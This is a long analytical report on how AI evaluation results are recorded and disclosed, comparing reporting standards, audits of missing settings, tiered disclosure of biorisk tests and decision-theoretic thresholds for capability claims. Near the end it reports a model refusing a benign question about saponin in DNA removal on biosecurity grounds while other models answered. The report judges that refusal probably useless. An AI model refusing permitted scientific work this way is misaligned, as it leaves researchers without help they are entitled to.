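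Batzner and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without such a format. Evaluators reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, because they had used different harnesses. The database keeps both scores and shows the differences in set-up alongside them. It also gives each run its own identifier and never overwrites an accepted record, so a correction appears alongside the original.

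The format has a field for whether a higher score is better, because 0.31 is a good score on a test of how often a model produces toxic text but a poor one on a test of how often its code works. If a setting is unknown, the file omits it and records that it is missing, because a default value inserted by software without notice would look like a reported setting.

Batzner and colleagues make few fields compulsory, which is the main difference from STREAM. They accept partial records because most existing results would fail a strict standard and be left out of the database. The database therefore shows more of what people have published, including how little detail they give, but its records are worse than a strict form would produce. Researchers who study trends across thousands of models will probably prefer the permissive form, but a release decision about one model needs the strict one.

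*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal despite its similar name, reviews 68 papers on reporting problems and groups the problems under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. It proposes a short card for each model, which a developer could post wherever people download the model. The card lists the languages and kinds of input tested, the capability and safety scores, and any risk assessments by outsiders. It separates scores obtained without worked examples in the prompt from those obtained with other prompting methods.

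The sample cards are easy to read but leave a lot out. The one for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, gives a score of 77.3 on a test of general knowledge but leaves the metric column blank. It also has no safety results or outside assessment, though it makes these gaps obvious. The tables have no columns for the number of attempts, the token budget or the uncertainty, so they could not support a claim that a model "cannot" do something. The most original part of the proposal is its process for handling challenges after publication. Dhar and colleagues want each report to name a team that answers challenges, link to a form for submitting them, and give a timetable for decisions. Confirmed errors should lead to corrections or new tests.

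### Guidance from governments

The American government's guidance is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. It is voluntary guidance for technical staff at companies that build, use or independently test AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft includes advice on qualifying claims and stating uncertainty. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and international guidance from July still cites the draft.

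*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for independent evaluators who run existing automated tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Its advice on recording the history of a test is unusually thorough. It recommends that evaluators write down each change to the prompts or settings, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and that they keep a record of the set-ups they discarded. It also recommends saving full logs, including those of any language model that marked the answers, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. A reader could then tell whether a score came from the first set-up or from one chosen after many attempts.

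The guide also recommends that evaluators split the test items, trying things out on a handful, tuning the set-up on 70–80%, and using the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. This is sound advice for a large benchmark, but it can leave a small one with too few items for a useful result. The invented test has fifty programs, which leaves ten to fifteen for the final result, and perhaps two or three of those would have modern defences. If there were two and the model failed on both, the 95% upper limit on the share of defended programs it could exploit would be 78%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. The guide does not cover tests of agents, such as this one, though the network says many of the same practices apply.

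The guide also excludes interpretation of results, so it sets no threshold. But evaluators must define the purpose of the test before they start, and that purpose guides their choice of benchmark, prompts and summary statistic. The network suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. If the full logs survive, another reader can calculate whichever statistic the evaluators left out.

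The network's members settled some of this when they met in San Diego in 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they agreed evaluators should state their objective, justify their methods and report each test separately. They also agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the headline findings, and that the rest of the report should keep its full technical detail. The two modes of Evaluation Cards are one way to do this.

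Participants in the discussions with industry also thought that report templates could be useful, but did not agree on how flexible they should be, given how much evaluations vary. They did not settle how much evaluators should publish when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, or whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. STREAM requires something like this for every test it covers, but some participants pointed out that many tests, including public benchmarks, do not measure risk at all. If they are right, a common record should require the risk model section only from users with a safety decision to make.

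European rules set requirements for the quality of the test itself. According to the network's guide, developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must show that their model evaluations are reproducible and have internal and external validity. Internal validity means roughly that the score reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, and external validity means that the result holds in real conditions. A developer that ran a poor test and described it honestly could do well under STREAM but would not meet these requirements.

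A second American draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST took comments until 6 October 2026. The method mainly concerns the design of assessments and is compatible with a common reporting form, but the form would be less useful. A hospital and a bank that each built their own assessment could report the results under the same headings, but readers could not compare their scores.

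### Rules for independent evaluators

Most of these proposals cover what happened during the test. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, also covers the relationship between the evaluator and the company whose model it tests. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks that helped write the standard, has published an account of how it follows AEF-1.

SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and it reports which versions it received and how long it had access to them. If the access was too limited to assess something important, SecureBio states this in the report. It discloses its funding and accepts none that depends on the results. Developers see a report before publication and may identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything,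 it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

These disclosures matter because two records with the same harness, budget and score can differ in how trustworthy they are. Every Eval Ever has a field for whether the developer or an independent party ran the test, but "independent" could describe an evaluator who had three weeks and full access or one who had three days and a filtered model.

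Independent evaluators also have reasons to withhold information that other users want. SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details, and it gives developers only overall statistics so that they cannot work out which tasks their models failed and train on them. But without results for each task, nobody outside can check whether failures cluster or compare two models question by question. STREAM partly solves the problem of dangerous details by having the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Something similar could work for task-level results, although readers would then have to trust that body's analysis.

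### What each proposal would add to the invented test

The invented safety team has thirty failures on ten defended programs and a sentence that says the model "cannot" exploit them. If STREAM covered hacking and the guide covered agents, the proposals would add the following:

| Proposal | Main users | What it would add to the thirty failures | Conclusion or threshold in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
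| STREAM | Outside reviewers of safety reports | Elicitation methods, uncertainty, and whether the failures could rule the skill out | Both, chosen by the developer |
| Evaluation Cards | Researchers and policy staff | Missing settings, the source of the result, and any conflicting scores | Neither, apart from the 5% flag |
| Every Eval Ever | Evaluation researchers and tool builders | Settings and, optionally, every attempt in full | Neither |
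| EvalCards | Model users and oversight bodies | The prompting method, outside assessments, and a route for challenges | Neither |
| International network's guide | Independent evaluators | Discarded set-ups, full logs, and the purpose of the test | Purpose only |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Readers of independent assessments | Access, funding, and redactions | The evaluator's own judgement of risk |

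Of the proposals, STREAM would make the word "cannot" the hardest to defend. The safety team would have to say whether failures on ten programs could rule the skill out and, for full credit, at what score. Given an upper limit of 26%, any honest answer would look weak. The other proposals would give a sceptical reader better grounds for an objection, but the team could leave the sentence as it is until someone objected.

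The proposals would also fit together quite well. An Every Eval Ever file could hold the attempts and settings, and the developer could attach its rule-out score as a separate entry with its own name and a date. The entry would record only the developer's own threshold, so a shared record could include it without binding anyone else. The date matters because a threshold chosen after the results came in may have been chosen to fit them. Preregistration in the international guide goes further, with evaluators approving the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model.

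None of the proposals has a section for advertising claims. SecureBio, however, publishes its own reports alongside the companies' reports, partly to keep others from taking its findings out of context. A launch page could link its claim to a card for the test, but the card would show the failures only if the laboratory had published them.

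## What developers publish and what they withhold

Three audits have measured how much of the documentation behind a typical score is public. They cover a large database of results, the biological-risk tests in three developers' safety reports, and the papers that introduced a dozen well-known benchmarks.

### A database of 102,000 scores

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues used their Evaluation Cards software to check about 102,000 scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. They grouped the scores into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and looked for the few settings needed to rerun the test. At least one was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No entry for an agent test included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

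The database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, fewer than 0.4% of the total. On average, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%. This gap is limited evidence against the developers, because so few pairs had both kinds of result and the outside evaluators also left out five-sixths of the settings.

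A missing field also doesn't prove that nobody published the setting. If a developer publishes its scores in a launch table and the temperature in a technical appendix, but only the table reaches the database, the software counts the temperature as missing. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the database is incomplete and that the results in it probably differ systematically from those it leaves out. The 0.0% is therefore good evidence that readers cannot rerun the developers' tests from this database alone, but weaker evidence that the developers never disclosed their settings.

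The audit's figure for benchmark documentation needs even more caution. The median benchmark has three of the 28 documentation fields filled in, or 10.7%. Most of the 28 fields are filled from descriptions that another program generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a generated description were 93% complete and the others 11%. The median benchmark has no generated description, so the 10.7% probably reflects how few benchmarks that program covers more than how well their builders document them.

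Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Most of these lone reporters were outsiders, so the figure doesn't show the share of scores that are developers' unchecked claims. Developers were the only source about 15% of the time for agent benchmarks, 13% for general benchmarks and under 1% for safety benchmarks. The 98.2% may be somewhat too high because the software misidentified some benchmarks. It identified 77.4% of a sample of 200 benchmark names correctly, and when it mistakes one benchmark for two, a result that two parties reported can be counted as two results with one reporter each.

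When different organisations scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. GPT-5's score on MATH-500 ranges from 84.7% on one website to 98.9% on another. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one evaluator reports 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reports 61.8%. However, Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the two evaluators may not have tested the same one. Without the evaluation settings, readers can't tell which score to use.

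### Three developers' safety reports

A database of scores contains little of the reasoning behind a release. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) read three safety reports from spring 2025 in full and graded every chemical and biological benchmark against STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually graded each test separately, though Gemini's tests had only one at first. All three authors then settled the disagreements, and the companies could object before the grades were final.

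STREAM has 23 criteria if each set of alternatives counts once. Sixteen of them were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and eight were fully met. No company came close to 16 in its reporting on a single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its version of ProtocolQA but 8 of 22 for another test in the same report. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Only Google reported confidence intervals for it, and only OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores.

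The missing details sometimes changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.)

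OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires finding all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI released its report, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have been hiding anything. But a safety team that relied on the easier single-answer format would have missed a real gain.

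Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said which results would have changed its conclusion. The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic, for example, used 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether answering them takes planning or only recalling facts.

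Three reports on one kind of risk cannot represent the industry, and all three models are now old. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, because some others had published too little to grade. The industry average at the time was therefore probably worse, though they also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies published. The grades show where the reports differ from one group's idea of good reporting, which the companies had not promised to follow.

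### The papers that introduced the benchmarks

Benchmark papers also leave things out. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) started with two reports whose scores for the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks. After an afternoon of reading, they could not decide which to cite. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they graded twelve well-known papers on how fully each described the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the causes of failure. An absent description scored 0, a partial one 0.5 and a full one 1.

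The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models. None fully described the harness either, mainly because none identified the software environment by its digest, a fingerprint that changes if the contents change. Several instead used a tag, a name that its owner can later attach to different software, so a researcher who follows the same instructions a year later may unknowingly run a different test.

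The gap between 0.38 and 0.66 is less reliable than it looks. One auditor graded each paper once, and graded two of them from an abstract and the project's web page. The agent papers average 0.44 in the harness category, which applies only to agents, so removing it would slightly lower their overall average, to about 0.36. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite, that the category pulls the average down. The grades for cost also seem inconsistent, because one of the older papers got full marks for reporting the computation used in training, while the paper on SWE-bench reported it too and got zero. None of these problems affects the finding that no agent paper reported what its test runs cost.

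### Why details go missing

Some details are missing because nobody did the work. Recruiting experts for a human baseline costs money, and so does running a test again under other conditions. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi put the price of running a large agent benchmark at thousands of dollars per model. That expense justifies testing on a subset, but not failing to disclose it. Cost cannot explain a missing temperature or token limit, because once a team has changed its harness to save the settings automatically, each further record takes almost no work. The change can also be small, since the patches that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote for two open-source harnesses are about thirty lines each.

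Haste better explains many of the small gaps. Developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure before release, and writing up test settings is easy to postpone. The expert scores missing from Google's report were in published papers, so neither expense nor secrecy explains the omission. Google may have run out of time, considered a comparison with its own models more useful, or disliked the comparison with experts, and outsiders can't tell which.

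Trade secrecy and security are both reasons for withholding information, and both apply mainly to elicitation. A prompt or harness that gets much more out of a model is valuable to competitors and may also help someone misuse the model. A developer that withholds it can always cite security, even if its main worry is a competitor. Publishing the amount of effort instead of the method would partly address both concerns. The developer could state how many hours its staff spent on elicitation and what kinds of tools they gave the model.

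Developers keep test questions private to avoid contamination. ISED argues that evaluators must hold back a large share of a test, since developers can use the published part to generate similar questions for training. The held-back part serves as a control, because a model that does much better on the published questions has probably seen them or close copies. This does not justify withholding every question, since one example reveals very little and the developer can black out the name of a dangerous virus in it.

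The benchmark papers omitted many of the same details as the companies, even though their authors had much less to hide. Few of them were protecting a product, and a software digest doesn't help an attacker. Habit and haste therefore probably account for most missing settings in both. They explain the missing elicitation details in the safety reports less convincingly, because the companies had real reasons for secrecy there.

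### Different readers, different parts of the record

If some details are too dangerous or valuable to publish, a developer can still show them to a smaller group. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the industry body for leading AI developers sorts the details of biological tests by who should see them:

| Tier | Readers | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
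| Public | Everyone | The research question, the general method, a sample question, the models tested, the main findings and the limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and elicitation |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

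The public tier already goes beyond the three reports from 2025, none of which included a sample question. Many of the experts the forum consulted wanted elicitation in the public tier, but they did not reach a consensus, so it went into the trusted tier.

ISED also divides readers into the public, trusted bodies and developers, but it wants evaluators to publish by default and withhold what would do harm, while the Frontier Model Forum wants information to spread only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. This difference in the burden of proof decides most doubtful cases. If nobody knows whether a description of a harness would help an attacker, ISED would favour publishing it and the forum would favour withholding it.

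The forum also lets the tier depend on the result. A developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test exposed a weakness that somebody could exploit. Readers can therefore infer something about the result from what is missing. If developers withhold a detail after 90% of dangerous results and 30% of harmless ones, its absence triples the odds that the result was dangerous. If haste or habit led them to omit it from 95% of harmless reports instead, its absence could raise those odds by at most about 5%. Careless omissions thus make deliberate ones harder to detect, and better reporting would make each remaining gap more revealing. A developer could avoid giving away the result in this way by fixing each detail's tier before the test and keeping to it whatever the result.

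Some experts told the forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability. A harness that failed to get dangerous help from a model is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeded, and outsiders need its details to judge whether the evaluators tried hard enough. This seems right for the hypothetical safety team's claim that its model "cannot" do something, but a harness that fails with this year's model may work with next year's.

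### Whether a divided record is still one record

The invented laboratory might publish its counts of successes and failures, give its prompts and harness to a government institute, and keep the working exploits to itself. This is still a single record in one sense, as long as all versions cover the same 150 attempts, none contradicts another, and the laboratory marks what it has removed from the public version.

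Besides consistency, decoupling requires that each user can apply their own threshold. A customer who wants to know how often the model succeeds can find out from the public version. An outside safety researcher may accept a claim that the model "cannot" do something only if its score had stopped rising as the budget increased, and checking this requires the budget curve. If the curve is in the trusted tier, the researcher must either accept someone else's judgement or leave the claim unjudged.

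STREAM uses attestation for withheld details, and Reed and colleagues counted a detail withheld for security reasons as disclosed if an outside body had vouched for it. For elicitation, they suggest that the outside body check whether the developer followed best practice and publish its conclusion. That would help, but the conclusion would depend on the outside body's own standard for best practice, and a reader with a stricter standard would not have the facts needed to apply it.

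An attestation can fix much of this if it lists facts about the test instead of only approving it. The institute could state that the version of the model tested had no safety training, that the evaluators made at least three attempts at each program, and that the score rose by less than one point over the last doubling of the budget. None of these facts would show an attacker how to build the harness. Readers with different thresholds could check each fact against their own requirements, whereas a bare approval would make them rely on the institute's threshold.

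Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely lets an outsider determine the exact conditions of a test, how far its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable findings. They want independent auditors to have access to models, internal records and staff, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. The auditors would publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and some regulators.

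In the invented case, an auditor could read the logs to find out how many of the thirty failures on defended programs were refusals and how many hit the text limit. The auditor could also discover runs that the laboratory had discarded. But the auditor could not recover logs that the laboratory never saved, and the old files would cover only ten defended programs. To fill these gaps, the auditor would have to run new tests, which take more time and require deeper access to the model.

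The public must also know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes this kind of auditing, so it has an interest in finding public disclosure inadequate. He and his colleagues are nonetheless frank about the weaknesses of audits, including the pressure on auditors paid by the companies they audit and how quickly findings go out of date when a company changes its model.

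### Whether a reporting standard changes behaviour

AI reporting standards are too new for anyone to know whether they work, but medicine has used the CONSORT statement, a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials, since 1996. According to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, more than 600 journals endorse it, typically in their instructions to authors.

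*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a systematic review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than journals that did not on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, and five of these differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. An abstract of the same review, *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting*, reports seven significant differences, perhaps because it uses 95% confidence intervals where the published version uses 99%.

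The single item with the largest significant gain was allocation concealment, the precautions that stop doctors from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61). They were about 1.6 times as likely to explain how the researchers had chosen the sample size or generated the random sequence. Descriptions of the treatments were no better. The gains came in technical details that authors can easily forget, like the temperatures and token limits missing from AI reports.

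None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so part of the difference may exist because better journals were more likely to endorse CONSORT. Turner and colleagues rate the validity of many of the evaluations as low or unclear. Three of the five authors lead the CONSORT group, but the team concludes that reporting in endorsing journals was still inadequate and that endorsement had been a weak intervention. They could not find out how many editors checked whether authors had followed CONSORT.

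A medical editor can refuse a paper, but an AI developer publishes launch pages and safety reports on its own website, where no editor can send them back for a missing confidence interval. If a voluntary standard improved outside evaluators' reporting by the same factor as the reporting of allocation concealment in medical trials, the share of basic settings they fill in would rise from 16.6% to only about 30%. The people who run leaderboards have power more like an editor's. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that they accept a file of settings with each score, check it automatically, and show beside the score which details the submitter left out. A leaderboard could also refuse to rank a score without its settings, though a developer whose model is already famous could stop submitting.

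## How the cost of error sets the evidence required

Even with a complete record, a safety team, a marketing team and a journal editor would have to decide how sure they need to be before acting. Decision theory gives a simple rule for this, based on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a system has some capability, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Each cost is the difference between the result of the wrong decision and the result of the right one. Treating the system as capable is a mistake only if it is not, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. Treating it as incapable has an expected cost of pM. It is therefore better to treat the system as capable when

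(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the threshold for acting on a claim is a 50% probability that it is true. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%.

Doctors have had this rule since 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the formula above. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when the disease is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

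The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a person's choice how they weigh one error against the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

No single threshold can suit every use of a test. Carro and colleagues point out that a system's skill at classification matters differently in healthcare and in entertainment recommendations. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and says a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change.

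### One record, three uses

Suppose all three users of the invented test are interested in the same proposition, that the model can exploit flaws it did not meet in training. The 18 successes are evidence for this, but some may be recall. Suppose also that the users gave the proposition a probability of 10% before the test, and that the result is five times as probable if the proposition is true as if it is false. They can then update with Bayes' theorem:

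posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36%. The costs in the table are illustrative, and the thresholds that journals, advertising law and company policies set may be quite different.

| Use | False alarm | Miss | F : M | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed to reach it from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
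| Safety | Unnecessary safeguards | An attack that safeguards would have stopped | 1 : 99 | 1% | None, since 10% is already above it |
| Advertising | Customers buy a tool that doesn't work | Lost sales | 4 : 1 | 80% | 36 |
| Publication | Researchers build on a false result | A true result appears later | 19 : 1 | 95% | 171 |

At 36%, the safety team should treat the model as capable, but the marketing team should not advertise the skill and the researchers should not publish it as established. These decisions are consistent because a company can sensibly guard against a capability before it has enough evidence to advertise it.

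The 18 successes did not change the safety team's decision, because the starting probability of 10% was already above its 1% threshold. Only evidence against the skill could change that decision, and it would have to divide the odds by more than 11. The thirty failures on defended programs are not enough to bring the corresponding claim about defended software below the threshold. If that claim also started at 10%, and a capable model would succeed in one attempt in twenty, thirty independent failures would leave a probability of 2.3%. The team would need 47 independent failures to get below 1%, and more if failures cluster by program.

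A 95% threshold is not the same as the 5% significance level used in many research papers. A p-value of 0.05 means that, if there were no real effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up 5% of the time. It does not mean that the effect has a 95% probability of being real. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates that in a well-designed comparison of two groups, a p-value of 0.05 favours a real effect by odds of only about 3 to 1. If the effect had a 10% probability beforehand, the result is a false positive 76% of the time. Counting every result with a p-value of 0.05 or less, instead of only those close to 0.05, lowers this to 36%, but Colquhoun considers that the wrong calculation for a single experiment.

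A journal that accepted such a result would therefore publish a claim that has a 24% probability of being true. By the formula, this makes sense only if a miss is at least three times as bad as a false alarm, a weighting that people don't usually associate with scientific caution. Colquhoun finds that raising the probability from 10% to 95% would take a p-value of about 0.00045. A p-value of 0.05 would be enough to reach 95% only if the effect already had a probability of 87%.

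### Different thresholds and different propositions

People who ask for "stronger evidence" in safety work than in marketing may want more certainty about the same claim, or evidence for a different claim. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present and robustly present. The same evidence can strongly support the claim that a capability is partially present and count heavily against the other two.

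The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time can be large. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking, and ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, completed 89% of the tasks at least once, succeeded in 52% of all attempts, and completed only 11% of the tasks every time. The standard error of the 52% figure is less than two percentage points, so more data would not close the gaps between the three figures, which measure different things.

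The first figure is pass@20. The last is often written pass^20, the chance that all 20 attempts succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives a way to estimate it from a larger number of attempts. If c of m recorded attempts at a task succeeded,

pass^k = (number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the m attempts)

averaged over the tasks. In the invented test, pass^3 is 6/50, or 12%, a third of pass@3.

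Which figure matters depends on what happens after a failure. An attacker can often try again, but a failed attempt can itself harm a business. In the study by Li and colleagues, the model changed the company's records and left them in the wrong state in about a tenth of failures, on average. To such a business, near certainty that the model can issue a refund is less useful than moderate confidence that it does so reliably. The choice of figure also affects how large the gap between models looks. Claude Opus 5 was 15 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B on single attempts, but 37 points ahead on tasks completed all 20 times.

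A claim that a system "cannot be made to" do something also covers prompts and harnesses that nobody has tried. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) identifies two differences between mainstream AI research and research on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). First, mainstream research shows what a system can do, while safety research must show what it cannot be made to do. Second, mainstream research reports average performance, while safety research must put limits on the worst case. Navaie treats these differences as independent. A team could look for worst cases and report only its successes, or look for harmful behaviour and report only the average result of its attacks.

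Navaie proposes that evidence for a safety claim should be stronger the more severe and irreversible the harm would be if the claim were false. He mentions aviation's design target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident statistics or list of known failure modes. He accepts that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance about a system that takes unlimited kinds of input. His proposed code of practice therefore aims for claims that outsiders can check and challenge, and does not certify any system as safe.

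Safety researchers may not meet this standard themselves. In Navaie's pilot survey of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its main claim. He graded all the papers himself and the sample is tiny, but the upper end of his 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%.

A safety team looking for danger also tries to show that a capability is present. It has to show that one is absent only when it wants to clear a system, so the contrast between showing presence and showing absence is slightly too simple.

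### Why grave harm lowers the bar

The philosopher Huw Price makes the general case for a low threshold in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a response to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of an AI "doomsday" and more of present risks. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is consistent with the formula. When M is much larger than F, the threshold is close to F/M, so a harm ten times as great lowers it about tenfold.

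Price takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts a very high rate of false positives to miss as few heart attacks as possible. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free to convict as few innocent people as possible. In both cases the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to risk the worse mistake. Price concludes that the burden in AI falls on those who would dismiss catastrophic risks. He suggests one in 10 million, about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk.

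Setting a low bar for treating a system as dangerous means requiring strong evidence before treating it as safe. A team with a 1% threshold acts as if the model lacks a capability only when the team is at least 99% sure of this. Price and Navaie therefore ask for much the same thing, though one describes a low bar for danger and the other a demand for very strong evidence of safety.

Price's principle applies to taking a risk seriously, which can mean anything from adding a monitor to cancelling a release. Suppose a miss costs 10,000 units and either response would prevent the harm. The probability threshold is 0.01% for adding a monitor that costs 1 unit and 9% for cancelling the release at a cost of 1,000 units. So someone could accept the argument and still oppose cancelling the release.

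M should also be limited to the harm that a response would prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this by including the treatment's effectiveness in one version of their formula. If a safeguard would stop only half of the attacks, M is half as large, and a threshold of 1% becomes about 2%.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If only the size of the harm matters, somebody can justify any precaution by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price considers it a fair objection in general and replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI at present, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

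This reply depends on those probabilities, which are disputed. Price grants that they are imprecise and rest partly on expert judgement, but the same is true of many risks, and someone who has to choose cannot wait for better numbers. Another reply is that the claimed size of the harm also needs evidence. If a predicted disaster becomes ten times as large but at least ten times less probable, the case for acting against it is no stronger.

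By the same reasoning, M in a capability test should be the average loss from missing the capability, because a capable model does not always cause a catastrophe. Suppose a model with some skill has a one-in-100 chance of leading to an attack that costs $10 billion. M is then $100 million, and if safeguards cost $1 million, the threshold is about 1%. Using the full $10 billion as M would give a threshold of 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low.

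Analysts must make this adjustment only once. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of double counting when the definition of a disease already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent. If "dangerous" meant "will lead to an attack", p would already include the one-in-100 chance, so M would be the full $10 billion.

### False alarms also cost

A safety team that thinks only about misses will set F close to zero and restrict almost everything. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how this can look to a user. A molecular biologist asked several models how saponin, a compound that breaks open mammalian cells, helps to remove human DNA from clinical samples before sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and all the open models in the comparison answered, and the biologist scored the best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek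 V4 Pro, at 85%. In another session, Anthropic explained in a notice that Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable.

One question is weak evidence of how often such refusals happen, but this refusal probably achieved nothing. Refusing a question that other models answer freely prevents very little harm, so M is small and the threshold should be high. This argument would not apply to a question that only the most capable model could answer.

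The formula already allows for false alarms, so this is an objection to a careless estimate of F. A team with a 1% threshold would accept up to 99 false alarms to avoid one miss. If each false alarm were ten times as bad as the team had assumed, its threshold would rise to about 9%. The invented model, at 36%, would still be above the threshold, but a model at 5% would now fall below it.

### When to test again

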